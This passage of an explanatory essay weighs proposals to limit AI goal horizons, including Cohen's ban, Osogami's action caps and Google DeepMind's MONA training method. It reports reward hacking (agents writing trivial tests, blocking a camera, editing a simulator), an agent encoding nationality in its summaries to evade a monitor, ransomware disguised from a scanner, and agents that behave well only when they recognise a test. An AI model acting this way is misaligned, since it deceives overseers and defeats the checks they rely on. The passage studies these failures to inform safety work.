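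Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. In the first, the agent knows nothing about the world or the designer's preferences. They picture a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want, and probably rearranges the world into something worthless. They call performance catastrophic if the expected true score is below a threshold between these baselines.

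To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true preferences:

I ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the threshold. The baseline b is the average true score from maximising the best unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that score. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

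The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The bound divides this by p because the outcome the designer identifies may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits and the bound to 2.33 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, or the plain text of a short novel, which a developer could easily supply. Other values give very different answers:

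| Threshold v | Baseline term b | Attainability p | Bracket | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2.33 bits | 290 bytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.21 bits | 26 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 3.98 bits | 500 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.33 bits | 290 gigabytes |

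Attainability matters most, and nobody has measured it for a real agent. The bound is also a minimum, so an objective that contains this much information could still be unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket counts the information needed to identify some safe outcome, which is far less than a full description of one unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. For the bracket to reach one terabyte with v at 0.5, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

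The bound also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout in London is bad would learn nothing about a blackout in Paris. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same score. The agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. This version of the bound depends on how attainable a whole group is, rather than a single outcome. If an agent could reach even one group half the time, the bound in the example would drop from 2.33 million bits to 4.66 bits.

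They argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case they analyse, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so grouping makes no difference. That assumption seems too strong for a broad group such as "the power stays on and the engineers remain in charge", which an agent could achieve in countless ways. The theorem shows how a fixed objective could fail, but it doesn't establish that real objectives need an impractical amount of information.

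### Less optimisation instead of a shorter horizon

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They replace the all-out maximiser with an agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from the harmless baseline)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is near zero, the agent behaves almost like the untrained robot. As λ rises, the agent departs further from that baseline to score well on the proxy. However little information the designer can pass on, some proxy, optimised with restraint, does better than the harmless baseline, provided that some of the plans that look equally good without that information might turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify which proxy or level of pressure a developer should use, or how large the improvement will be.

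Limiting how hard an AI optimises is different from limiting its horizon. The theoretical model includes plans and outcomes but no deadline, so a developer could apply gentle optimisation pressure to a ten-year goal or extreme pressure to a ten-minute one. Developers already restrain optimisation when they keep an AI model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early.

The argument also applies to verifiable goals. An agent rewarded for passing software tests has a consequentialist objective, because its reward depends only on the test results, not on how the agent got them. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. Then it changes the simulator so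 that its code still passes. Outages fall and the tests keep passing until there is a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues' theorems cover objectives that a designer fixes in advance. A designer who kept correcting the objective while the agent worked might need much less information at the start. The researchers also leave open whether the results apply to a model that has finished training, since it may no longer be optimising any explicit objective.

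### Why tests may not reveal the danger

Cohen sees a dilemma for developers who can't guarantee a safe objective and rely on tests to catch a dangerous agent. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, because it might succeed. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well, since it must pass to be deployed. Researchers might therefore spend years showing that their tests work on the best available agents, and learn nothing about the first agent able to recognise a test.

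Suppose 10% of a certain kind of agent would escape if they could, and evaluators give an agent of this kind 20 fake opportunities to escape. If dangerous agents have a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, only 12% of them will pass all 20. A clean record then lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous from 10% to 1.3%. But if they recognise 99.9% of tests, a clean record lowers it only to 9.8%. Tests are useful while agents still fail to recognise some of them, so Cohen's argument applies more to very capable agents than to current ones.

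Cohen's dilemma also depends on the agent's goal horizon. An agent whose goal ends with the current task has no reason to behave well during a test for the sake of an opportunity next month. It might still cheat to get a better score, but evaluators would be more likely to notice. This may be the best reason to favour short goal horizons, but it holds only if the agent's goals really are short-term.

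### The proposed ban

Cohen and colleagues would support their proposed ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents with strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Their proposals include mandatory reporting and production controls. In the interview, Cohen defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

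The definition covers some agents that would do no harm. Cohen thinks some long-term planning agents could in theory be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them without risking building dangerous ones. He would relax the ban as the science improved. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act about as competently as the people they imitate, however much computation they use.

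### Designs that keep some of the benefits

A developer could also build an agent that has no reason to care about the outside world. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described such a design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent works with a person in a sealed room over a series of episodes, and it cares only about its reward in the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its advice will affect the world, but its reward is settled before the advice leaves the room.

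The sealed room matters as much as the short episode. An agent with a short horizon and an internet connection might still gain by seizing something before the episode ended, like the servers at a price of 0.5. But a sealed agent can't trade or answer customers all day, so companies would be under pressure to build agents without the room. The design also doesn't ensure good advice, because an agent that cares only about its reward in the room has no reason either to harm the outside world or to protect it.

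Bengio and colleagues propose going further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and report how uncertain the answers are. People could use it for research, or to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm before allowing it. But someone could also ask it which of a thousand plans would make a company most valuable in ten years and then carry out the one it picks, in which case the Scientist AI and its user would together form a long-term planning agent.

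A softer approach, which Osogami (2025) proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, is to cap the number of consecutive actions an agent can take without consulting a human. His simplest rule allows up to T actions in a row, after which the agent must consult a human, and only once there is good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning. If several agents worked together, the cap would apply to their combined actions.

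Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed cap on how many the agent may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the cap. Osogami admits that malicious developers could get around this, and he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

A cap on actions is easier to check than a limit on goals, but it doesn't restrict how far ahead the agent's goals extend. An agent could pursue a ten-year plan in short stretches, and a person could approve each stretch without seeing the whole plan. The cap also relies on the kind of evidence that Cohen distrusts, because an agent could behave well during all the shorter trials. Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a date it had already chosen.

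### How a regulator would recognise a prohibited agent

A ban needs a definition that an inspector can apply, but even the broader word "agent" has no agreed meaning, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET describes systems as more agentic when they pursue more complex goals in more complex environments, plan independently and act directly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also counts open-ended action over long time horizons as a sign of agency. Any of these descriptions would be hard to turn into a legal boundary.

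An inspector could learn little from the discount factor (γ) in a developer's training code without knowing how long each step lasts. With γ at 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if each step takes a second and more than two months if each step takes a day. A legal limit would have to be set in hours or days and also cover planning that the system does after training, because someone could run a model trained only on short tasks in a loop that keeps returning to the same long-term plan.

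Cohen's definition depends on what developers designed an algorithm to do, which an inspector could check from documents and code. It would not cover a system that developed long-term goals by accident. To set a capability threshold, he suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and estimating the computing power needed to train an agent with them. Systems trained with less would be exempt. He calls this method crude and expects it to include some harmless systems.

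Osogami argues that training compute is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning while they run. Counting the compute they use while running as well wouldn't solve the problem, since agents can save results for reuse or divide the work among many copies.

Measures of task horizon are more developed. In its *AI Action Plan comment*, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, asked the US government to lead the creation of formal standards for when and how developers should measure several capabilities, including long-horizon autonomy. Such a standard could help regulators decide which systems are capable enough to worry about, but it would not measure how far ahead those systems' goals reach.

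No law appears to use planning horizon as a criterion. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This presumption can cover a large chatbot with no aim beyond its next reply, but not a smaller model running a ten-year plan. An annex also lets the European Commission consider a model's level of autonomy, which is probably the closest current law comes to considering its planning horizon. Some more drastic proposals also don't limit planning horizons. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research.

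## The case for long tasks with short-sighted training

Some researchers would let agents take on long tasks but never train them on the long-term results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for an early version of this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They want developers to break long tasks into short steps that people can understand, and to judge each step separately.

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI whether to fund a screening programme for a slow-growing cancer. Nobody will know for decades whether the advice was right. But the AI could find the relevant trials, check how each one assigned its patients, extract the results, estimate the cost and write a recommendation. A statistician could check each step within hours.

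If the reward for the final recommendation also counts toward the earlier steps, the AI might extract results in whatever way makes that recommendation look impressive, even when each step is judged separately. Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent this.

### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's action at step t to increase the discounted sum of current and later rewards. MONA adjusts it to increase

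rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step and Aₜ is the non-myopic approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what actually happens later. In a task with three steps, these are the rewards that count towards each action:

| Action | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
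| First | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ | r₁ + A₁ |
| Second | r₂ + γr₃ | r₂ + A₂ |
| Third | r₃ | r₃ + A₃ |

During training, the agent attempts the whole task as usual. The developer then splits the record of the attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard training algorithm on every step as if it were a complete task.

A MONA agent can't learn by working backwards from later rewards, which is where reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power.

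A made-up example shows how this removes the incentive for a multi-step hack. An agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 and lead to code that earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.7 and lead to code that earns 1. Ordinary training with γ at 1 adds the two rewards, so it reinforces the trivial tests, which total 1.7 against 1.5. MONA counts only the reward for the tests at that step, so it reinforces the thorough ones, which earn 0.9 against 0.7. This works as long as the overseer rates the trivial tests at least slightly lower, even without realising that they are the first half of a cheat.

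An agent trained with MONA can still be rewarded for a hack that takes a single step. When it writes the program, for example, it could include a list of the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and it would receive the reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the distinction between single-step and multi-step hacks precise. In their diagram, each arrow represents a causal influence, and an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but stop at the current step under MONA. They still run through the approval, so the agent has a reason to make its plan look better than it is.

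Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch and less dangerous. An agent has fewer options in one step, and it can't use early actions to reach a situation that no person understands. Developers can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage, though nobody knows how small the steps must be for a strongly superhuman system.

Under MONA, the immediate reward rₜ can depend on an outcome as long as the outcome arrives within the step. If a whole task fits into one small step and a program can check the answer, the developer can reward the answer and may not need any approval. MONA's drawbacks are therefore small for short, verifiable tasks and arise mostly in long ones.

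### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and one in a grid world. In the main comparisons, both training methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether they credited later rewards to earlier actions.

The first experiment models a developer who relies on an agent to help measure the agent's own work. The agent reads a simple programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but is not told to consider how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes code, and most of its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. The copy's score for the tests counts only a tenth as much, and longer code lowers the reward.

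Gemini was already good at problems like these. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. It tested one text function only on single words, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times on a list already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on code that returned a constant.

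The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had trained on.

The result depends partly on the grader. If trivial and thorough tests are equally correct, and only correctness earns reward, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Lindner thought the grader had probably favoured thorough tests anyway, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the grader's bias realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but it means MONA needs an overseer that at least mildly prefers the honest first step.

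Some single-step hacking also appeared, with code that contained a separate hard-coded answer for each test. The researchers fixed this problem as developers usually do, by adjusting the reward, in this case with a penalty for long code that removed the incentive.

### An agent that hides its reasons

In the second experiment, an agent summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application using only its summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

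The MONA agent got roughly that score. The ordinary agent scored nearly 1, which it could only have done by using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both agents. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

The ordinary agent had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, which in this data meant the agent should accept her, it described the gap between her income and spending favourably. When she was English, it warned that the same gap needed careful consideration.

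The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made a hidden code easier to discover than an open statement. Developers therefore can't rule out hidden reasoning just by not training against a monitor.

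To test whether the trick took two steps, the researchers also gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy's decisions were nearly as good as the agent's, so slanted summaries alone were enough. Later, the agent made better decisions than the copy because it had learned to read its own code.

In both experiments with language models, the model could already do the first step fairly well. It didn't have to learn a difficult plan from the approval, as it would have to on a long research project.

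### An agent that blocks a camera

The third experiment uses the grid world with the camera, which is much simpler but allows longer sequences. The agent should push one box into a hole on a 4×4 grid, and the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box, loses 0.01 per move, and has at most 50 moves. If the agent blocks the camera and pushes in a second box, it gets almost twice as many points.

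The researchers worked out the best strategy under a correct reward, which subtracts a point for every box after the first. They used the value of each position under that strategy as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a worse overseer.

With an optimisation horizon of one step, the agent did the job properly. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. Noisy approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. At such horizons, real rewards count for a fixed number of steps, and approval is used after that.

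When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. To use this, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, which is unlikely outside a toy world. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

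They also trained neural networks on the grid with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last two rows below show the final rates, which Heath (2026) calculated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the data that Google DeepMind released.

| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: reward used in training | Higher | Lower |
| Coding: separate high-quality tests | Lower | Higher |
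| Loans: average reward | Nearly 1 | About 0.4 |
| Loans: effect of changing nationality | Large fall | Little change |
| Grid: episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Grid: episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

MONA might have succeeded only because its agents never came across the hack. To test this, the researchers started MONA training from a network that always cheated. It unlearned the cheating in about the time a new network took to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives, not just what it happens to try. But the approval came from a program that already knew the right solution, and few human overseers will be that well informed.

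A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several forms of collusion, including hiding hints about their limits in the size of their bids, but they always returned to honest bidding. MONA agents also bid honestly, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

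### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could make approval more accurate by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the result as the approval instead of asking a grader about the summary. The MONA agent soon learned to slant its summaries by nationality, and the copy responded to the slant even though it hadn't been trained to. Multi-step hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

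They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves a step if it would help.
2. The overseer judges how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score.
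5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the resulting score.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each step.

The last option is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The main experiments with language models used option 2, and the failed loan experiment used option 4. Option 3 has a similar but less obvious flaw. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and push up the approval without explaining why.

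Heath, an independent researcher, set out to explore this range in the camera world. He replaced the perfect approval with two simple statistical models, one estimating the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two.

In the best run with calibrated predictions, the agent never hacked the reward, but it mostly failed at the task, showing the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. His runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent could learn to do the task or learn to hack the reward.

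His method also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks. MONA's main appeal is that it works when the overseer can't recognise a hack, but approval couldn't be learned this way in that case. Heath left options 4 and 5 for future work, so the failed loan experiment remains the more direct evidence about approval based on outcomes.

### Can the agent surpass its overseer?

If an agent gets credit only for steps that its overseer appreciates in advance, it may never do much better than the overseer could. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. They think an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn a move like the 37th by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol. That move looked like a mistake to top players but later proved brilliant.

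Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging to MONA than its designers do. Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators found it strange but not senseless. Some openings that Go programs discovered look bad at first, but Filan says people can often see the point by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur player, or of a program of that standard, to measure how far the trained program could surpass its evaluator. Lindner liked the idea.

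Lindner's main reply is that people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had. He often thinks a student's research proposal is excellent, although he would never have come up with it. A team of experts could judge even better. He expects MONA to produce systems well above human level in some areas, perhaps good enough to automate safety research. But he doesn't expect it to match the best that outcome-based training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

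A theorem partly supports using short-sighted training for long tasks. If the approval for each step equals the result an expert would get by taking over immediately afterwards, an agent that maximises immediate reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert chess player might win 60% of games from a position if she chose the next move herself, but 70% if someone else made a better move and she played on from there. The better move earns more approval, so the agent learns to make it.

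This assumes the approval is accurate, but a person's guess about the future may not be. It also measures success by the same reward the agent might be hacking. A developer could go further by making each improved agent the overseer of the next. With perfect estimates, that procedure is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that ends up with the same strategies as ordinary reinforcement learning, including the hacks.

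### Approval for a good result reached badly

Richard Ngo raised a different problem in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). To approve a step, an overseer has to imagine where it leads, and can misjudge that imagined future as easily as a real one. In Filan's retelling of Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without noticing that the book will be propaganda. The approval therefore rewards the first step of a long plan to mislead people.

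Lindner agrees that such a plan could be the best possible strategy even under MONA, but he doubts that training would find it. The agent would have to come across a first step that looks better to the overseer than the honest alternative, and most preparations for a hack look odd. Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee, and they note that an agent might already have goals of its own and choose a step that commits its later selves to those goals.

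Filan narrowed the problem to cases where the overseer correctly foresees that a step will lead to a high score but misses the dishonest way of reaching it. If the overseer doesn't foresee the score, the step gets no extra approval, and if the overseer foresees both the score and the method, they disapprove of the step. Lindner thinks it is rare to foresee the score and miss the method when a person simply thinks a plan through, though he accepts that a prediction market could produce this combination.

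An overseer may be able to predict that a proposal will meet its target but have no idea how. This may be more common than Lindner expects, because people delegate so much. For example, an agent might propose hiring a contractor or launching another program with a clear target. Lindner said that approving such a proposal amounts to rewarding the outcome early, and that he had no general solution.

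### Is it worth the cost?

A developer willing to accept a weaker agent could accept the same loss of performance from other safeguards instead, such as better monitoring, more careful graders or more human reviewers. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree for current systems. They recommend improving monitoring first and don't advise training today's models with MONA.

The MONA paper's argument concerns systems that can outwit a monitor. In its example, an agent that earns money by controlling a computer discovers that it can email ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, so the developer uses the scanner's warnings as a penalty in training. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the ransom arrives too late to count toward the reward for sending the emails, so the agent gains nothing by disguising them. The paper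 compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

A developer could keep the monitor out of training and use it only to flag problems. But someone then has to respond to the flags, and retraining the model until they stop creates much the same pressure to disguise failures as training against the monitor does. The case for MONA is therefore strongest where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

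A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why, if MONA worked, companies weren't already using it to train agents that operate computers. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that AI companies aren't efficient enough to have adopted every good idea already. He also said that MONA often lowers measured reward, and that there was not yet enough serious reward hacking to justify that reduction.

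The commenter also worried that an agent trained only on a judge's opinion would learn actions that look good but achieve nothing. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient, but not useless. If a careless overseer approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the job is to book a table, the next approved step is to go back, and then to click on the booking link. Shah suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, and making each step about 100 clicks long so that the overseer has something meaningful to judge. Errors in booking a table show up quickly, but in the screening example, an overseer might approve a flawed assumption at every step and never see the consequences.

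Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this kind of training can produce systems that are powerful enough. He had described the idea in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* after hearing it from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk. Byrnes asked in a comment on the MONA post whether MONA was the same idea, and Shah confirmed that it was and traced it to Paul Christiano. Shah saw the paper's contribution as stating the idea more rigorously, separating it from other methods called process supervision, and testing it.

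The experiments don't resolve Byrnes's doubt, because none of them requires an agent to discover something its overseer didn't know. People often make discoveries by trying things that experts consider pointless. An engineer who builds a hundred batteries learns which materials last, including some that no reviewer would have picked. A MONA agent could build the same hundred batteries and use the results within the project, but training would reinforce choosing an unpromising material that turned out well only if an overseer had approved of the choice beforehand.

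Another commenter on the post suggested recovering some of this by having a weaker, trusted model make the decisions and gradually learn which ideas work. A stronger model would offer advice and be rewarded only for how highly the weaker model rated it, so the reward would give the stronger model no incentive to hide a plan in its advice. But the trusted model would be learning from outcomes, so developers would need some other reason to trust what it learned.

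## The case against limiting the horizon

Supporters of a limit acknowledge that it would have drawbacks. Barak and Edelman expect people to lose little by using short-term systems, and MONA's designers would accept weaker agents to get safer ones. Opponents think the drawbacks are too great, or that a limit restricts the wrong thing. They argue that some valuable work can't be checked early, that whoever drops the limit gains an advantage, and that an agent that doesn't care about the future won't avoid harming it.

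### Work that nobody can check early

Suppose a city builds flood defences that are meant to halve the yearly chance of a serious flood, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of 20 years without a flood is 90% if the defences work and 82% if they do nothing. Someone who began 50% sure that they worked would be only 52.5% sure after those 20 years. Engineers can at least test a flood wall before anyone relies on it, but diplomats have no comparable way to test their efforts to prevent a war.

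New institutions raise a similar problem. A central bank can hire economists and publish forecasts in its first year, but its founders care more about whether it will refuse to print money for a desperate government 30 years later. An agent setting up the bank would have good reason to concentrate on the hiring and the forecasts if it had to show a verifiable result when it finished.

Research is more varied. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts it by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, progress means a higher number, such as a score for predicting text. Biology and physics have no single number, but experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In philosophy, and in some of the planning for how to control future AI, people can only think and argue, and Carlsmith calls this conceptual research. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual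 research, however original it was, because physicists could test its predictions.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that rewarding an AI for verifiable insights doesn't reveal how many it overlooks. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that the same difficulty arises when an AI suggests designs for new models, and that he saw no reason for it to be worse in safety research unless the AI was deliberately withholding ideas.

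A limit to verifiable goals could also favor capabilities research over safety research. Another commenter observed that developers can ultimately measure an AI's capabilities by the revenue it earns, while judging its safety depends on fallible human opinion. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and he fears a period in which AI rapidly speeds it up while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. A limit could bring this about if it let agents improve AI models but kept them away from the parts of safety research that are harder to check.

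Carlsmith's own plan weakens this objection. He thinks a lot of safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well. He would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

### Can a short-sighted AI do safety research?

Carlsmith hopes for AIs that can safely do every part of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at least as well as the best human experts. Although the field aims at a good long-term future, he suggests that individual systems could work on limited tasks with nearer goals, and he gives MONA's method as an example.

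Steven Byrnes thinks this is a contradiction. Part of a top researcher's job is to make sure the pieces fit together into a workable plan, and an AI restricted to the pieces can't do that. If people have to do it, Byrnes doubts that developers could turn large amounts of computing power into safety research very quickly. Carlsmith needs that speed because he worries that human researchers will be too slow.

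Carlsmith and Byrnes also disagree about whether long-term work needs long-term training. Carlsmith says that training on distant results takes a lot of time and that examples are scarce. Byrnes answers that people went to the moon without practising on earlier moon landings, because they had a distant goal and could plan for it.

Byrnes illustrates this with an AI that cares only about someone pressing a reward button. Its owner gives it an account holding $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. Before pressing it, he will spend a year after the withdrawal looking for lawbreaking or other misconduct. He doesn't need to be good at evaluating AI, because he can hire competent lawyers and accountants. Byrnes thinks this arrangement could automate much of the economy, until an AI became able to steal the button or manipulate its owner.

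Byrnes thinks that an AI without long-term goals isn't good enough to do the alignment research people want from it, and that an AI with them is easy to make useful but hard to make safe. Opponents of a limit can use the first claim, but the second is a reason to worry about lifting one.

In reply, Carlsmith is willing to assume that the AIs must be able to make and pursue coherent long-term plans, and says that very little in his essay depends on using myopic AIs. But he maintains that an AI can judge whether a long-term plan is good without pursuing the plan's goal itself. It could make that judgment in five minutes, he says, in exchange for a piece of candy. People could also supervise without delaying the work, by reviewing it as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem.

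The candy example separates understanding a plan from wanting it to succeed, just as a retired general can pick the better of two battle plans in a war she has no stake in. But the assessor gets the candy long before anyone knows whether the plan worked, so it is rewarded for satisfying whoever hands out the candy. Someone also has to notice if the plan is failing in its third year. A developer could keep the long-term goal in a written brief and ask for a new five-minute assessment every week, based on the latest evidence. That might keep a project on course without any one system having a distant goal, but the arrangement as a whole would still pursue one and could carry some of the same dangers.

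A contributor to *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* agrees with Byrnes that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, and thinks capable agents will tend to repair gaps in what they care about. For example, someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays because they don't care about money that day will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change. This seems right for an agent that cares about money the rest of the week. It applies less clearly to an agent that only ever cares about its current task, because nothing it wants later would make it regret what it ignored earlier.

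### Splitting a long job into checked pieces

Neither Byrnes nor Carlsmith has an experiment that settles how much a short goal horizon would limit what agents can do. Some evidence from July 2026 helps a little. The programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means moving existing software to another programming language or platform. Programmers can check each piece of the new program against the old one, so no agent needs a goal beyond its own piece.

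This suggests that a limit on goals would hinder an agent little even on a very large job, provided that someone can divide the job and check the parts. A port is close to the ideal case because somebody has already made most of the design decisions. An agent inventing a new product has no earlier version to compare its work with.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what Byrnes has in mind. In two case studies, agents worked on open research questions that human researchers had also studied. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

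Byrnes could reasonably take this as a sign that competent work on the pieces doesn't add up to good research. But the agents may have failed because they had poor judgement or weak ideas, and a more distant goal might not have fixed either. The rejections also count slightly against the claim that research has no early check, because the original authors could tell that the work wasn't good enough without waiting years to see what came of it. But experts can be wrong about such things, and there were only two cases.

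OpenAI already works mostly with short, well-defined tasks, according to its internal figures. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

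These figures measure how long agents run, and OpenAI cautions that research as a whole will probably speed up less than its individual measures suggest. Still, researchers evidently find agents useful without handing over the long-term decisions. We can't tell from this how much more useful agents would be if they made those decisions too.

### Whoever lifts the limit gains

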